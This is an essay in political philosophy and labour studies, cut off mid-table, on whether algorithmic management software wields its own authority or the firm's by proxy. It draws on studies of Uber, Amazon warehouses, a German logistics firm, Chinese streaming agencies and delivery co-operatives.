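# Whether algorithmic bosses exercise machine authority or human authority by proxy

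## What does it mean to say that software is someone's boss?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work: assigning tasks, setting pay, and evaluating, rewarding and dismissing workers. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms made the practice familiar in the 2010s, and employers in warehousing, retail, manufacturing and office work have since adopted it. The economist Yanis Varoufakis calls such programs "algo-bosses". Scholars disagree about whether the word "boss" fits. A worker who takes instructions from a program may be subject to the program, to the company that runs it, or to market pressures that leave the company little choice. Which it is affects whom the worker can sensibly blame or bargain with.

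*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) describes how Uber's app assigned trips at the time of the study. When a passenger requested a ride, the program sent the request to the closest driver, who had 15 seconds to accept it. The driver could decline only by letting the time run out. Each lapsed request lowered the driver's acceptance rate (the share of requests accepted), and a driver with a low rate and poor passenger ratings risked a review or immediate deactivation, which meant losing access to the work.

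Who gave that driver an order? No Uber employee picked the driver for the trip, though people at Uber had decided that refusals would count against drivers. The passenger requested the ride but didn't choose the driver. By Uber's own classification, the driver received an offer rather than an order, because the driver was an independent contractor who was free to decide where, when and how often to drive.

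In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2015) report on a nine-month study of Uber drivers' experiences. They found that the company had significant indirect control over how drivers did the job, while it promoted them as entrepreneurs. They also concluded that talk of technology and algorithms itself helps structure the unequal relation between company and driver. If such language can favour one side, anyone who bases an argument on it should use it carefully.

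### What the software does

Lee and colleagues defined algorithmic management as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" together with the "surrounding institutional devices" that support them in practice. The institutional devices matter because, without a rule that drivers can lose access for a low acceptance rate, the 15-second request would be little more than a notification.

They matched three features of the ride-hailing apps to three roles of a human manager. Pairing drivers with passengers corresponds to making decisions, the map that shades areas where fares are surging corresponds to supplying information, and the ratings and acceptance rates correspond to evaluation. The review article *Algorithmic Management* describes a later scheme by Kellogg and colleagues that divides the functions into direction, evaluation and discipline. In their scheme, software directs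 workers by restricting what they can do or recommending what they should do, evaluates them by recording and rating, and disciplines them by rewarding some and replacing others.

Outside the platforms, employers tend to automate management functions piecemeal. *Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) lists scheduling programs that forecast customer demand and set shifts at short notice, voice analysis that scores call-centre workers for empathy, and warehouse systems that rate each worker's speed and fire those who fall behind. The paper also reports a scheme by the sociologist Alex Wood, which classifies systems by how much human managers still do. Managers step in when prompted by a "conditional" system, are not needed to run a "high" system, and cannot intervene in a "full" system. Most known examples are conditional, and ride-hailing is one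 of the rare high ones. So in most workplaces with an algorithmic boss, the worker still deals with a human supervisor, who acts on the program's output.

### Four relations in one word

The word "boss" covers at least four relations: power over someone, authority, domination and subordination. A factory foreman may well stand in all of them to the people on the line, so everyday speech has had little need to separate them. Software may stand in some of these relations to a worker but not others.

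"Power over" is one party's ability to substantially affect another's interests, options or beliefs. Uber passengers have some power over drivers, because a run of one-star ratings lowers the average on which a driver's access to work depends. But nobody would call passengers the driver's managers, since they cannot tell the driver to start at six or to work on Sunday. A company can also have power over drivers without giving orders. If it shades part of a city map to advertise higher fares, it changes what drivers believe and where they go.

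A position carries de facto authority if people generally accept orders from it as binding. A shift supervisor who tells a shop assistant to restock the freezers has this authority if the assistant goes because the supervisor said so, and not merely from fear of the sack or because the freezers look empty. Legitimate authority is authority that people ought to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) points out that writers outside political philosophy often use "legitimate authority" to mean what philosophers would call de facto authority.

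The drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed often did not treat the app as an authority. One rejected a distant pickup on the assumption that the system had made a mistake, since three other drivers were sitting close to the passenger. Another had gone as far as 17 miles for a pickup, reasoning that few drivers were out and no one else was closer. Both judged the request on its merits. Drivers also accepted requests because of the acceptance-rate rule, but a rule with a penalty behind it is evidence of power over them and not yet of authority. (This was an interview study with 21 drivers, 19 of them part-time, so it cannot say how common either attitude was.)

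The most influential account of legitimate authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anything could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". We weigh ordinary reasons against each other. An order from a legitimate authority gives us a reason to do whatever is ordered, along with what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain considerations that would otherwise count. Suppose a supervisor tells a shop assistant to deal with the freezers first, but the assistant thinks the bread aisle is more urgent. The bread aisle may still need attention, but the assistant should no longer act on that reason. The exclusion has a limited scope. A manager whose authority covers only duties at work can exclude the consideration that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the task is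 dangerous or immoral.

When does anybody have that standing? Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out Raz's conditions:

- The subject would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following the orders than by not following them. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
- The matter is one where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself (the independence condition).
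- The orders come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the subject (the dependence condition).

Kirby asks whether subjects must also reliably believe that the authority meets the other conditions. Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", but Kirby finds other passages in Raz's work that suggest the opposite.

A dispatch program might satisfy the normal justification thesis better than a human dispatcher, at least on the narrow question of which car is nearest, because it has data on many cars and each driver sees only a few. The dependence condition is harder to apply because it requires an attempt to weigh the driver's reasons. It is unclear whether a program attempts anything, or whether any attempt belongs to the people who designed it. If authorities must be knowable, secrecy is also a problem, since Uber and Lyft would not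 reveal the details of how they assigned trips.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz bases authority on the wrong kind of reason. If I would do better by following your directions, I have a reason to follow them, but that does not obviously give you a right to my obedience. A driver would be foolish to ignore a navigation app that always finds the fastest route, but ignoring it wrongs nobody. If Darwall is right, accuracy alone could not make a program an authority.

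Philip Pettit and other neorepublican philosophers treat domination as the opposite of freedom. They define it as being subject to a power that one cannot control, whether or not anyone uses it. On Pettit's view, a café owner who may dismiss staff at any time, for any reason, dominates them even if the owner is kind and has dismissed nobody in ten years, because their security depends on the owner's goodwill. A worker whose account a company could close at will is in the same position, even if the company never closes it.

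If domination is defined this broadly, it could be found everywhere. A driver's passengers, for example, would count as dominating the driver because they could, in principle, all leave one star on the same day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) recounts Pettit and Christian List's reply that people who merely could gang up do not dominate anyone unless they form a group agent, an organisation that counts as one agent with its own goals and decisions. A firm ordinarily is a group agent, but passengers scattered across a city are not. Neorepublicans also tend to hold that only agents can dominate, where an agent is something able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. If a program is not an agent in this sense, it cannot dominate anyone on their view, whatever effects it has on the people who work under it.

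Subordination is standing below another in a lasting relation of command or rank. A ward nurse is subordinate to the charge nurse even when no orders come, and even on annual leave. A plumber who follows a householder's instructions for an afternoon is not subordinate to the householder. Stark and Vanden Broeck (2024), in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, deny that platforms produce subordination of the familiar sort. They argue that systems of ratings and rankings can be badly imbalanced without being a supervisory hierarchy, in which each supervisor also has a supervisor. In their terms, platforms co-opt people, whereas hierarchies command them. If they are right, a driver can be under considerable power without having a rank in any hierarchy.

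### Employment as agreed direction

Most workers who take orders have agreed to take them, within limits. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, gave economists their standard model of that agreement. In Simon's model, the parties to a sales contract settle on a particular task and a price, while a worker under an employment contract accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later from an agreed range. Simon used the model to derive the conditions under which rational parties would prefer an employment contract to a sales contract, and the limits they would place on the employer's authority.

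The employer gains flexibility, and the worker runs the risk that the employer will misuse it. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012) turned this trade-off into a laboratory game in *Use and Abuse of Authority*. A worker can do one of three tasks. Business conditions can turn out in two equally likely ways, and the parties learn which only after they have made the contract. The surplus is the revenue minus the worker's cost.

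| Task | Cost to worker | Revenue in state 1 | Revenue in state 2 | Average surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 160 | 30 | 95 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 190 | 230 | 80 |

The best sales contract names task 2 in advance and produces an average surplus of 100. An employer with authority can wait to see which state occurs, order task 1 in state 1 and task 2 in state 2, and produce a surplus of 160 every time. But because the wage is already settled, the employer can earn another 30 in either state by ordering task 3 instead, which costs the worker an extra 130 in state 1 and 90 in state 2.

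When the players were strangers in every round, employers ordered task 3 in roughly half of the cases, although they had announced with nearly all employment offers that they would not. Workers grew wary, and the share of employment contracts settled at about 40 per cent. When players could recognise one another from round to round, abuse was much rarer and more than 80 per cent of contracts were employment contracts. Some employers avoided ordering task 3 out of fairness, and others because workers might leave them. I would be cautious about applying these percentages to real jobs, because people who need the wage for rent find it harder to refuse an offer than laboratory players who lose some points.

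Not every economist accepts that employers have authority. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer's power to assign tasks is no different from a customer's power over a grocer. Bartling and colleagues answer that the customer has no legal right to direct the grocer's activities, so the grocer faces no risk of an abusive assignment. The law gives employers such a right but also limits it. The German industrial code, for example, lets an employer determine the content, place and time of work "in equitable discretion" where contracts and other rules leave them open. *A Legal Basis for Workers as Agents* (James, 2001) argues that the default rules in common-law countries put employees under managerial control even without a formal written contract. The conference paper *Hierarchy and Protestant Ethic* (2026) takes the opposite extreme from Alchian and Demsetz, rereading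 Simon's model as a formal study of social domination.

### The manager in the middle

Many of the people who give orders at work are employees themselves. Economists describe this with the terms principal and agent. A principal is the party on whose behalf, and for whose goals, another acts. In the textbook unit *The Firm* the employer is the principal and the employee is the agent, and the contract between them is incomplete because it cannot cover what the employer really cares about, how hard and how well the employee works. ("Agent" here means someone who acts for another, which is a different use from the neorepublicans'.)

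A supermarket manager who is an agent in the economists' sense may still have authority over sixty people. She draws up the rota, approves leave and sends people home. The staff must follow her orders because the company has a right to direct them and has delegated part of that right to her. To delegate is to hand decisions to someone else while keeping the right to instruct them, review their decisions and take the power back. A regional director can tell the manager to cut Sunday hours, reverse a dismissal she has made, or give her post to someone else, whose orders the staff must then follow.

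A delegate can have real power over people without being the principal. A manager whose authority comes from the company can give the good shifts to her friends, and head office may never find out. The company's authority explains why her orders count, but not how much of what happens to the staff is her doing.

Software may not be a delegate of the same kind as a store manager. Jarrahi and colleagues write of "the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms", but they also stress that algorithms have no purposes of their own. People in the organisation must define the objectives, supply the data and choose whether to act on the output automatically. A store manager has ambitions and opinions and can refuse an instruction. Stark and Vanden Broeck reject the idea of delegation. They point out that some of what these systems do was never a manager's job, and that people and machines carry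 out the work together, which leaves no single delegate to compare with the store manager. Jarrahi and colleagues also observe that the same software can strengthen management as a whole while reducing the power of individual managers. A store manager whose rota now comes from a program, for example, has fewer shifts to allocate.

### The candidate answers

People give four answers to the question of who rules the worker. These answers can be compatible. Someone could hold, for example, that a program has power over drivers but only the firm has authority over them.

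One answer is that the firm's owners and managers rule the worker through the software. On this by-proxy view, the 15-second request came from Uber, much as a letter comes from its sender and not from the postal service. James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad defend a version of this view for the gig economy. It fits the standard neorepublican position that only agents dominate, though they can do so through institutions and systems.

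The machine-authority view is that a system can itself hold power or authority over workers. On this view, the request came from the dispatch system, even though Uber owns the system and profits from it. Varoufakis describes workplaces in which algorithms assign workloads and cut workers' hours or dismiss them, using efficiency standards that the algorithms generated. Defenders of this view need to explain when a system's effects on people count as its own power, and the philosopher Seth Lazar has proposed conditions for that.

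Others see the market as the boss, rather than the firm or the program. William Clare Roberts reads Marx as saying that market forces dominate producers in something like the way a master does, because producers must make what is most profitable, not what they think best, or lose out to those who do. Applied to ride-hailing, this would mean that the people who set Uber's rules are also under orders of a sort, and that a company that was more lenient with drivers who refuse trips might lose passengers to a stricter one.

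The remaining answer is that nobody rules. A driver facing a countdown may be like someone in a storm, who is vulnerable to it but not its subordinate. The comparison is imperfect because people made the process that affects the driver and could have made it differently. Some theorists think that is enough for domination, even when there is no dominator to name. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on domination offers Varoufakis's warehouse and delivery workers, who typically cannot contest the system's decisions, as a possible example.

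## Who sets the goals and rules of today's management software?

A rule that closes a worker's account after too many refusals exists because people chose to count refusals and set a limit. If those people work for the firm and can still change the rule, the by-proxy view can explain where the worker's orders come from. If the rule came out of a process that no one at the firm directed, the view's proponents have more to explain.

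In the early years of ride-hailing, it was fairly clear who set the rules. The indirect control that Rosenblat and Stark found at Uber worked through the company's own rules. Management software has since spread to employers who buy it from suppliers, bargain over it with staff, or train it on past data, so more people may have helped shape any given rule.

### Tracing an order back to a goal

Take an invented food-delivery firm that scores its couriers every week and closes the account of anyone who falls below a cut-off. The formula is:

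score = 0.6 × acceptance rate + 0.4 × (average rating ÷ 5)

One courier accepts 65 per cent of the jobs the app offers her and has an average rating of 4.2 out of 5. Her score is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.84, or 0.726. The cut-off is 0.70, so she keeps her account. Then the firm raises the cut-off to 0.75, and the following Monday the program closes her account, although her work has not changed.

The message that tells her so comes from the program. Behind it lies a series of decisions, which in a firm like this might fall to the following people:

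| Step | In the invented firm | Who decides | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Fewer late meals at a lower cost | Directors | Directors, as far as investors and competitors leave them room |
| Measure | Acceptance rate and ratings stand for good, reliable work | Operations managers, with advice from analysts | Operations managers |
| Weights and cut-off | 0.6, 0.4 and 0.70 | An analyst proposes them and an operations manager approves them | The operations manager |
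| Learned prediction | None at first | Engineers would choose the data and the training method | Engineers, by retraining or removing the model |
| Order | The program closes an account | Nobody, case by case: the program applies the formula | Any manager with permission to block a closure |
| Appeal | The courier fills in a form | A support worker | The support worker's manager |
| Revision | The cut-off rises to 0.75 | The operations manager | The operations manager or the directors |

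Neither the courier nor the customers appear in the last two columns. Customers supply the ratings, but they didn't decide that ratings should make up 40 per cent of the score that somebody's job depends on.

The weights matter as much as the cut-off, though they are easier to overlook. If the analyst had swapped them, giving 0.4 to acceptance and 0.6 to ratings, the courier would have scored 0.764 and passed the higher cut-off. The analyst may have picked 0.6 and 0.4 because they looked reasonable. The choice of measure is even easier to overlook. The firm cannot observe reliability directly, so it counts accepted offers. A courier who turns down jobs from a restaurant that always keeps her waiting therefore gets the same mark as one who has gone home without logging off.

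What an appeal can achieve depends on what the support worker is allowed to do. If he may only check the arithmetic, he cannot help, because the program did the sum correctly. If he may make exceptions, he can restore this courier's account. Either way, only an operations manager can lower the cut-off, so a courier can win her appeal without changing the rule for the next one.

### When a trained model picks the cut-off

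Suppose the firm now stops choosing the cut-off itself. Engineers train a model on past records to predict the firm's profit at different cut-offs, and the program adopts whichever one has the highest predicted profit. These are its (equally invented) predictions for the coming month:

| Cut-off | Couriers removed | Predicted profit, ignoring hiring costs | Predicted profit, with €100 to replace each courier |
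| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 20 | €40,000 | €38,000 |
| 0.75 | 50 | €42,000 | €37,000 |
| 0.80 | 110 | €41,000 | €30,000 |

The program sets the cut-off at 0.75 if the engineers leave hiring costs out of their definition of profit, and at 0.70 if they include them. The courier with 0.726 loses her account in the first case and keeps it in the second. Nobody at the firm typed in either number, but her job depended on a person's decision about what to count as a cost, and that person may not have been thinking about couriers.

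The firm still makes many of the decisions here. It chose profit as the goal, measured monthly. It also chose the formula for the score, the range of cut-offs the program may try, and the penalty for falling short, and it can switch the model off. But it no longer decides what the cut-off is or when it changes, so it doesn't decide which couriers fall below it. If couriers become easier to replace, the cut-off may rise without anyone at the firm deciding to raise it.

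Revising the cut-off also works differently. An operations manager could put it back to 0.70 in a few minutes, but she would first have to notice that it had changed. With three candidate cut-offs and one formula, she can check the program's calculations by hand. A model that used hundreds of inputs and gave every courier a separate cut-off would be much harder to check, and she might have to either trust it or remove it.

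### How often software decides alone

Surveys show that management software is common, but they show much less about how often it acts without a person. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on an OECD survey of mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, which the OECD also summarises in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 per cent, and the figure for Japan was 40 per cent.

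These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counted as an adopter if it had any one of 15 kinds of tool, from software that allocates shifts to software that maintains a leaderboard, and a tool could qualify even if it only collected data about workers. The definition also covers both full and partial automation, so a program that suggests a rota counts the same as one that imposes it. Tools for more consequential decisions were rarer. Across the six countries, 14 per cent of managers reported software for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23 per cent for rewarding good performance.

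Managers' opinions give some indirect evidence about who decides. Sixty per cent of those whose firms used the tools said their own decisions had improved, and the OECD attributes this partly to managers having more autonomy. Managers who report more autonomy presumably still make some decisions. But 28 per cent complained that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent that they could not follow the software's logic. A manager who approves a recommendation she cannot follow is formally responsible for the order, but perhaps has not decided it in any stronger sense. Managers also have an interest in saying that their firms still need them, so their answers are not neutral evidence.

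*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Parliament, distinguishes three levels of autonomy. In AI-assisted management, a manager reads a dashboard and decides. In AI-augmented management, the system proposes a decision, such as a set of shifts, and a manager approves it. In AI-automated management, the system acts with little or no human involvement. The paper concludes that most current systems assist or augment managers, though these systems still often make work more intense.

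The survey results also differ widely. In 2024, 42.3 per cent of EU workers in one survey were affected by algorithmic management, while only 14.5 per cent of firms in another said that they used it. Denmark had the highest share of any country in the first of two surveys of workers, at 70.1 per cent, but a below-average 47 per cent in the other. Much of the difference comes from wording, because workers asked about "a computer programme" and managers asked about "software to partially or fully automate" monitoring are answering different questions. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reports a figure that seems more relevant, but making decisions "with" an algorithm could describe any of the three levels. The 2024 surveys were also too early to cover the language-model agents that have since taken on managers' jobs.

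### Amazon's letter about dismissals

The best-known claim that software dismisses people came from an attorney for Amazon. In September 2018, after a warehouse worker complained about his dismissal, the attorney wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints of unfair labour practices. Lecher (2019) made the letter public in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the attorney wrote that Amazon's system generated warnings and terminations for quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". At one Baltimore warehouse, Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in just over a year, roughly a tenth of the workforce.

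Even on the attorney's account, people were involved at several other steps. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* describes managers who asked workers each day about unexplained absences from their stations and could stop a warning if they accepted the answer. The company also evaluated its standard performance measures four times a year. It based the targets on factors such as customer demand and a site's location, according to Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers*. The attorney therefore described a system that could dismiss workers on its own, but under standards that Amazon's staff set and reviewed.

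An Amazon spokesperson said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated employees, and the company told KUOW that the attorney's statements were in error and that it was trying to correct the record. Tangermann's *Amazon Used An AI to Automatically Fire Low-Productivity Workers* quotes a company statement that it never dismissed anyone without first coaching them, but notes that Amazon gave no specific examples of inaccuracies.

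The two accounts can both be true. Amazon told CBS News that managers may intervene in dismissals, but a supervisor can have the power to stop a dismissal without having given any input to it. We would learn more about the system from knowing how many of the 300 cases supervisors had looked at and how many dismissals they had stopped. Courts later had to examine a similar question about Uber's dismissals. Neither account suggests that the software set the targets that the 300 workers missed.

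### Who can change a warehouse record

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) examines what happens in Amazon's warehouses between the software recording a worker's output and the worker being penalized. Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers for two years from September 2020 and interviewed 16 workers, each from a different warehouse. Scanners log every item a worker handles, and the system uses the log to calculate a "rate", the number of tasks completed per hour. Workers on the forums said that newly hired pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, were expected to complete more than 200 tasks an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. Workers who fall short risk discipline or dismissal.

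If a worker scans nothing for a few minutes, the system records "time off task", and the worker has to explain the gap to a manager. The manager may clear it or issue a warning. One interviewee said that more than two hours meant instant dismissal. Another had worked for an hour that the system recorded as a break, and she believed she avoided punishment because she was on decent terms with management. Managers also enter codes by hand for jobs that the scanners cannot follow, such as restocking workstations. One interviewee said that some managers edited the records to hide hours that would make their own figures look bad.

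Cheon and Erickson call the manager in this role a "context prober", and they found that workers felt subordinate to both the manager and the system. The managers were less predictable than the system. Even when a program applies the same threshold to everyone, two workers with the same gap in their scans can therefore get very different results, because one manager believes the explanation and another doesn't.

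Workers also alter the record. One described scanning a book and then its shelf ten times in a row before putting all ten copies away together, which made him look extremely fast. Others logged out for five minutes when the system assigned them a badly spread-out route, so that it would reassign the route. These tricks change the formula's inputs but not the formula, and because they help workers meet the target, they may do little to persuade Amazon to lower it.

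None of the interviewees was a manager, and the study recruited them from forums where people often discuss their struggles with the rate. Their accounts are good evidence of what an appeal is like for the worker but weaker evidence of why managers edit records, and they cannot show who in the company chose 200 rather than 150.

### A system that people bargained over

The most detailed study of the earlier steps comes from Germany. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) followed a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees as it introduced software from a supplier with about 50. They call the companies LogisticsCorp and AnalyticsTech. They drew on 16 interviews with managers, engineers and data scientists, two workshops, company documents, and two days at one site, where they talked informally with workers.

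The software uses wearable and fixed sensors to measure manual work. It identifies movements such as walking, lifting and bending from thousands of data points a second, then calculates walking distances, waiting times and the share of awkward postures. LogisticsCorp's central production managers wanted better data because, as their head put it, a lot had come "from gut feeling". They had no particular savings in mind when they began.

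Their plans then needed approval from the works councils, which represent employees, because German law requires it before an employer introduces technology that could monitor performance. After a trial at four sites, management and the works councils agreed that workers could refuse to take part, that the company would use the data only in anonymous form, and that nobody would take measurements during breaks. The software could monitor individuals in real time, but the agreement kept LogisticsCorp from using it that way.

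Workers also had some leverage while engineers were collecting data. Engineers reported that workers who distrusted the sensors left them off, removed them from the measuring points or deliberately slowed down, any of which could spoil the measurement. Managers therefore worked hard to assure workers that there would be no individual monitoring and no job cuts, but some still called themselves "lab rats".

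That leverage disappeared once the data had been collected. Process engineers worked with data scientists and local managers, but not with the workers, to review charts and propose new layouts, packaging machines and shelving. One engineer estimated that a project could involve as many as 500 charts. One engineer stressed that the algorithm "doesn't tell you what's bad in the process". Identifying the problems required people who knew the work, but the company no longer asked the workers. Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that the system concentrated knowledge in management's hands even though management had not set out to monitor anyone.

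Management at LogisticsCorp planned to use figures from the best-performing sites to set targets for the others. A worker in a slower warehouse might then face a number that no manager had picked, because it was based on what colleagues elsewhere had achieved. But managers had chosen the principle that slower sites should catch up with faster ones, and they could drop it. The supplier, AnalyticsTech, also lost influence as LogisticsCorp, which at first depended on it to run the software, spent several years training its own engineers to do the analysis.

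This is a single case from a country with strong rights for employee representatives, and it was chosen because the technology was unusually advanced. A company without a works council could have bought the same software and switched on the individual monitoring.

### Rules that arrive in the algorithm's name

Managers may present their own demands to workers as an algorithm's. *Constructing Algorithmic Authority* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese agencies that recruit and manage live-streamers, drawing on nine months of fieldwork and 44 interviews with streamers, former streamers and agency staff. The platforms own the algorithms that decide which streams viewers see. The agencies' managers treated those algorithms as volatile and uncertain among themselves, but described them to streamers as transparent, fair and responsive to effort. They built this account into training,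 performance rankings and standards of appearance, and many streamers came to blame themselves for poor results, though some later grew doubtful and left.

In such cases, the instruction to stream longer or buy better lighting because "the algorithm" rewards it came from the agency, which could have withdrawn it. The name attached to a rule is therefore poor evidence of who wrote it. It is more useful to find out who chose the rule and who can change it. At Amazon and LogisticsCorp, the evidence on both questions points to management, even where a program may have issued the final order. Amazon's workers could sometimes get a record corrected, while LogisticsCorp's works councils could change the rules because the law let them refuse the whole system. A firm that lets a trained model set its cut-offs no longer chooses those numbers, but it still chooses the goal and can revise the numbers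 as long as somebody there is checking them.

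## Is the firm, or capital as a whole, the real boss?

Managers at Amazon and LogisticsCorp set most of the rules that reached workers through software. This doesn't prove that management rules the workers. The software might do things that managers neither foresaw nor wanted, or managers might have had little choice about the rules because competitors would have driven a more generous firm out of business.

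*Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) defends the by-proxy view in detail. It argues that "bosses", meaning a company's owners and managers, dominate couriers and drivers through the company's software, and that this would remain true even if the software ran with almost no human involvement.

### The case against the bosses

Their argument has five premises:

1. One party dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices in ways that the other cannot control. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as interference, and so does removing it.
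2. The bosses of a platform company have this power over its workers. They control what workers know, which tasks they do and how, and how the company assesses, rewards and punishes them.
3. Owners and managers coordinate through shared beliefs and joint intentions, so together they form a group agent.
4. An algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how the company uses its power. "Directly" means that instructions can reach workers without a person having to interpret them or decide on them first.
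5. Even if the system needed no human intervention, the morally relevant moment would be the one when the bosses choose to introduce it and continue to sustain it.

Muldoon and Raekstad conclude that the bosses use the algorithm to dominate the workers. They call this "algorithmic domination", though their definition of the term requires only the kind of power described in the fourth premise and sets no condition on who holds it. It even covers Gwilym David Blunt's fictitious legislator, who rules through automata and then dies. They take no position on whether only agents can dominate. They limit their claim about bosses to workplaces, where they think we can clearly identify the people responsible.

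The definition of interference is broad. For example, Uber interferes with a driver's choice by counting refusals against him, even if he declines the trip anyway, because he can no longer decline without penalty.

Some neorepublicans reject the second premise. Philip Pettit and Robert Taylor argue that workers can have considerable control over their work if labour markets are open and competitive, or if everyone receives a basic income. A courier who could find an equally good job tomorrow can threaten to leave, and her boss has to take the threat seriously. Muldoon and Raekstad reply that many gig workers are migrants or belong to other marginalised groups with less access to secure jobs. They see this as a disagreement about how capitalist economies work, not about what freedom is.

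They treat the algorithm as a tool, but conclude that it lets bosses interfere more often and makes them less likely to compromise. A human supervisor can watch only so many people and can sometimes be persuaded to change a decision. An app can change the price of every job in real time, and a courier who complains to the company may get a template reply. The comparison with a letter and the postal service understates what the software does, since the postal service doesn't help the sender watch the recipient.

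The idea of a group agent comes from Christian List and Pettit, who developed it partly by studying how votes can go wrong. Imagine three directors who have agreed to introduce a dismissal program if, and only if, it is both accurate and lawful:

| Director | Is it accurate? | Is it lawful? | Should the firm introduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
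| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on accuracy and lawfulness and then applies its own rule, the firm introduces the program, although two of the three directors oppose it. The decision follows from the positions the firm has adopted as a firm. A worker who loses his job to the program could reasonably blame the firm, even though most of its directors opposed the program.

This supports Muldoon and Raekstad's remark that the powers belong to the corporate entity. It fits less well with their claim that owners and managers have joint intentions. A nurse whose pension fund holds Uber shares indirectly owns part of Uber, but she probably has no intentions about how it assigns trips. It is safer to say that the corporation dominates the workers, and that its directors and senior managers act on its behalf.

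### Does choosing a system make its owner the author of what it does?

If the software acts alone, the argument depends on the fifth premise, and Muldoon and Raekstad give that premise only one sentence. Someone who chooses a system may be responsible for what it later does without being the author of each act, and having power over the people it affects is different from both.

Suppose a supermarket chain hires a manager who dismisses a shelf-stacker out of spite. The chain is responsible because it gave her the power to dismiss people, but the decision was her own. If the shelf-stacker appeals and head office upholds the dismissal, the chain adopts her decision as its own. Even before the appeal, the chain had power over him, because it could have dismissed him itself or reinstated him.

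Unlike this manager, software feels no spite, and it may have no reasons of its own. Even if the program didn't decide to dismiss a worker, it doesn't follow that its owner did, because some events happen without anyone deciding on them. If a badly fixed shelf falls on a shopper, somebody may be to blame for the fixings, but nobody decided that it should fall on her.

The case of a loose animal shows even more clearly that someone can be to blame for harm without having power over the people harmed. A farmer who lets a bull loose on a public footpath is to blame if it charges a walker. But if he can't call it off, he has put the walkers in danger without gaining power over them, and he would be in danger himself if he took the same path. A farmer with a well-trained guard dog does have power over walkers, because he can send it after one and let another pass, which gives them a reason to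 stay on good terms with him.

Power can also pass to people who never chose the system. A woman founds a school whose statutes require it to expel any pupil who misses ten days. Eighty years later, after her death, the school expels a girl who missed eleven days while her mother was ill. The founder chose the rule, but she no longer dominates anybody. If the governors can change the statutes, they have power over the girl, even if none of them has read the rule.

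These cases suggest that the bosses' original choice matters less than whether they can still stop the system. Muldoon and Raekstad do mention that bosses "continue to sustain" it, and the by-proxy view is more convincing if it relies on this part of the premise. But leaving a system switched on isn't enough, since the farmer also leaves his bull on the path. The firm needs effective control, meaning it can in practice know what the system is doing, correct it, overrule it and replace it at a bearable cost.

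Muldoon and Raekstad define domination by what someone can do, so bosses can dominate workers without deciding every order themselves. Before the invented delivery firm had a model to set the cut-off, it could close the account of the courier who scored 0.726. It can still close or restore her account now that it has the model, so it dominates her in both periods. If she wants her account back, she should ask a manager who can overrule the program, even if that manager can't explain why the cut-off moved.

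### Couriers who own the platform

To support their view, Muldoon and Raekstad compare commercial delivery apps with the software that CoopCycle, a federation, provides to co-operatives that their workers own and run. Like a commercial app, CoopCycle's software uses couriers' locations to match them with orders and calculates routes and delivery times. If a Deliveroo courier and a co-operative's courier both get their jobs from an app, but only the Deliveroo courier has a dominating boss, then the app alone can't explain the domination. On this argument, the difference is who owns and controls the app.

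*Navigating Political and Economic Realities Through Governance at CoopCycle*, from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, reports that the CoopCycle federation had grown to 70 co-operatives and collectives. Each member has one vote, and members jointly decide what the developers work on, according to CoopCycle's *Empowering Riders, Redefining Delivery*. On mainstream platforms, by contrast, operators can control task allocation, pay and complaint handling, while workers usually have little influence over any of them, according to *OpenCourier* (2025), which proposes an open protocol for community-owned delivery platforms. The Consortium's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies* argues that co-operatives counter algorithmic domination because workers choose the standards used to coordinate and evaluate their work.

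*Chained to the App* (Schreyer 2024) compares a multinational delivery company in Germany with a small collective that uses CoopCycle's software. To show that ownership makes the difference, the comparison would have to keep everything else the same. Six former Deliveroo workers founded the collective, which had 15 members in January 2021. Human dispatchers coordinate the work, and riders can agree with them to depart from the software's suggestions. Riders can decline orders, and the app compiles no performance scores. The software could show customers where a rider is, but the collective chose not to use this function because customers who watch a dot on a map expect it to keep moving.

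So the collective's riders have different owners, but they also have milder software and a person to talk to. A better test would fill in all four cells of this table:

| | Software scores and closely directs couriers | Couriers can decline or overrule the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
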